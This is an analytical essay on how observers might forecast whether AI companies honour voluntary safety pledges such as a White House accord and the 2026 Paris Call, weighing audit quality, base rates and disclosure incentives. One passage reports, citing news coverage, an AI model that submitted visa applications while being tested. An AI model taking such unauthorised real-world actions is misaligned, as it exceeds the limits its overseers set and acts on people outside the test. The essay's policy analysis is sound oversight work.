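Hiring an auditor is also much easier than submitting to a rigorous audit. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Desai, who heads a firm that sells AI assessments, points out that the accord does not define who may conduct an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm would benefit from stricter standards, but the objection is sound. An auditor that helped to design the controls, or that is allowed to examine only a few of them, can produce a favorable report of little value.

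An observer could instead predict whether a company will publish a report detailed enough to show which controls failed. Only five of the sixteen companies scored in 2023 had published results of adversarial tests, so it is reasonable to assume a 30% chance that a company with an auditor will publish such a report. Multiplying that by the 89% gives about 27%. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline, so the observer has to choose one. The end of 2027 would allow a full year.

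### The Paris Call

Governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026, at a meeting hosted by President Macron. The companies included Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not sign.

Anyone who plans to score the signers will have to establish who they are, because the published lists differ. *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) lists nine countries and nine companies. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries and ten companies, adding the developer Sakana AI but omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

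The text contains four promises that bear on what developers do:

- They will disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. All sixteen companies in the 2023 scoring already described what their models could do, so only the disclosure of risks might require something new.
- They will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". A company that seldom admits outside evaluators could say that this is its existing practice.
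- They will have a way to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. OpenAI already had a system for halting its models' output.
- Together with governments and researchers, they will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository for them.

The promise to build a repository is the easiest to check, because the repository will either exist or not. But the declaration gives no date for it, and no single company promised to build it, so each signer can blame the others if it never appears.

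Few companies would have to change anything to sign this declaration, so a signature should barely change an estimate of how a company will behave. Stanciuc reports that the French safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration is too weak. The declaration also sets no shared limit on risk that a company could later exceed.

A pledge without dates, such as the Paris Call, can still lead to firmer commitments. The White House accord had no dates for its first two months, and the Seoul commitments added a deadline that the 2023 commitments had lacked. For now, observers can set their own test. By November 9, 2027, a public repository should contain results from every company that signed, in a comparable format, and each developer should have named an outside evaluator for its newest model. Observers can also make a rough comparison with Google and Meta, which did not sign. If those two disclose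 as much as the signers do, the Paris Call probably added little.

### How far lessons from other industries apply

There are too few AI companies to calculate a precise base rate. Only six signed the accord, so one company's change of mind shifts the success rate by 17 percentage points. Belina's study of control audits, by comparison, covered more than 29,000 yearly reports. An observer has to borrow rates from other industries or accept a wide range, and either choice leaves room for disagreement.

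The companies are also watched more closely than most websites or chemical plants. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that the White House task force's first action was prompted by an Anthropic model that submitted visa applications while being tested. By mid-October the task force was telling developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). If one of the six companies has no auditor in January, journalists and regulators will probably notice within days.

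That attention justifies a higher estimate for actions that outsiders can see. It helps much less with conduct inside a company, such as the lapse in Anthropic's safeguards that the company was slow to notice. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". The officials who are watching also sponsored the accord, so they may not be eager to announce that it has failed.

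AI safety rules are also less settled than accounting rules, so a clean report from an auditor hired under the accord should count for less than one under Sarbanes-Oxley, at least until the companies agree on how to define a failure.

The GDPR is a closer parallel, because companies learned what the law required while trying to comply with it. If AI follows the same course, companies may rate themselves lower as standards become clearer, even where their safeguards are improving. An observer who sees more reported failures in 2028 than in 2026 should check whether the standard has changed before concluding that conduct has worsened.

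Harsh scoring may also discourage candor, as the risk of lawsuits probably did under Sarbanes-Oxley. A published ranking can have this effect, though an investor's private estimate can't. If a ranking takes points from Anthropic for disclosing four incidents and none from a company that discloses nothing, both companies have an incentive not to disclose incidents.

Publishers of such rankings can reduce the problem by recording separately whether a company kept its promise on time and whether it reported any shortfall before someone else found it. A company that reports its own missed deadline is still marked as having missed it, but earns credit for honesty. Companies could game this by admitting trivial flaws and hiding serious ones, so scorers should give credit only for admissions that do the company some harm, such as by delaying a release or making public the failure of a major safeguard.

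The largest difference concerns the promise to hold back a dangerous model. Researchers can test thousands of cookie banners, but a company may face that decision only a few times, under pressure from competitors and while holding much of the evidence itself. A good record of publishing frameworks and hiring auditors only weakly predicts what it will do then. A wrong forecast would also do far more harm. Governments can tolerate a 10% chance that a company hires its auditor late, but not the same chance that it releases a model capable of helping someone build a biological weapon. They therefore need outside tests for promises of this kind, even when they have good reason to trust the company.
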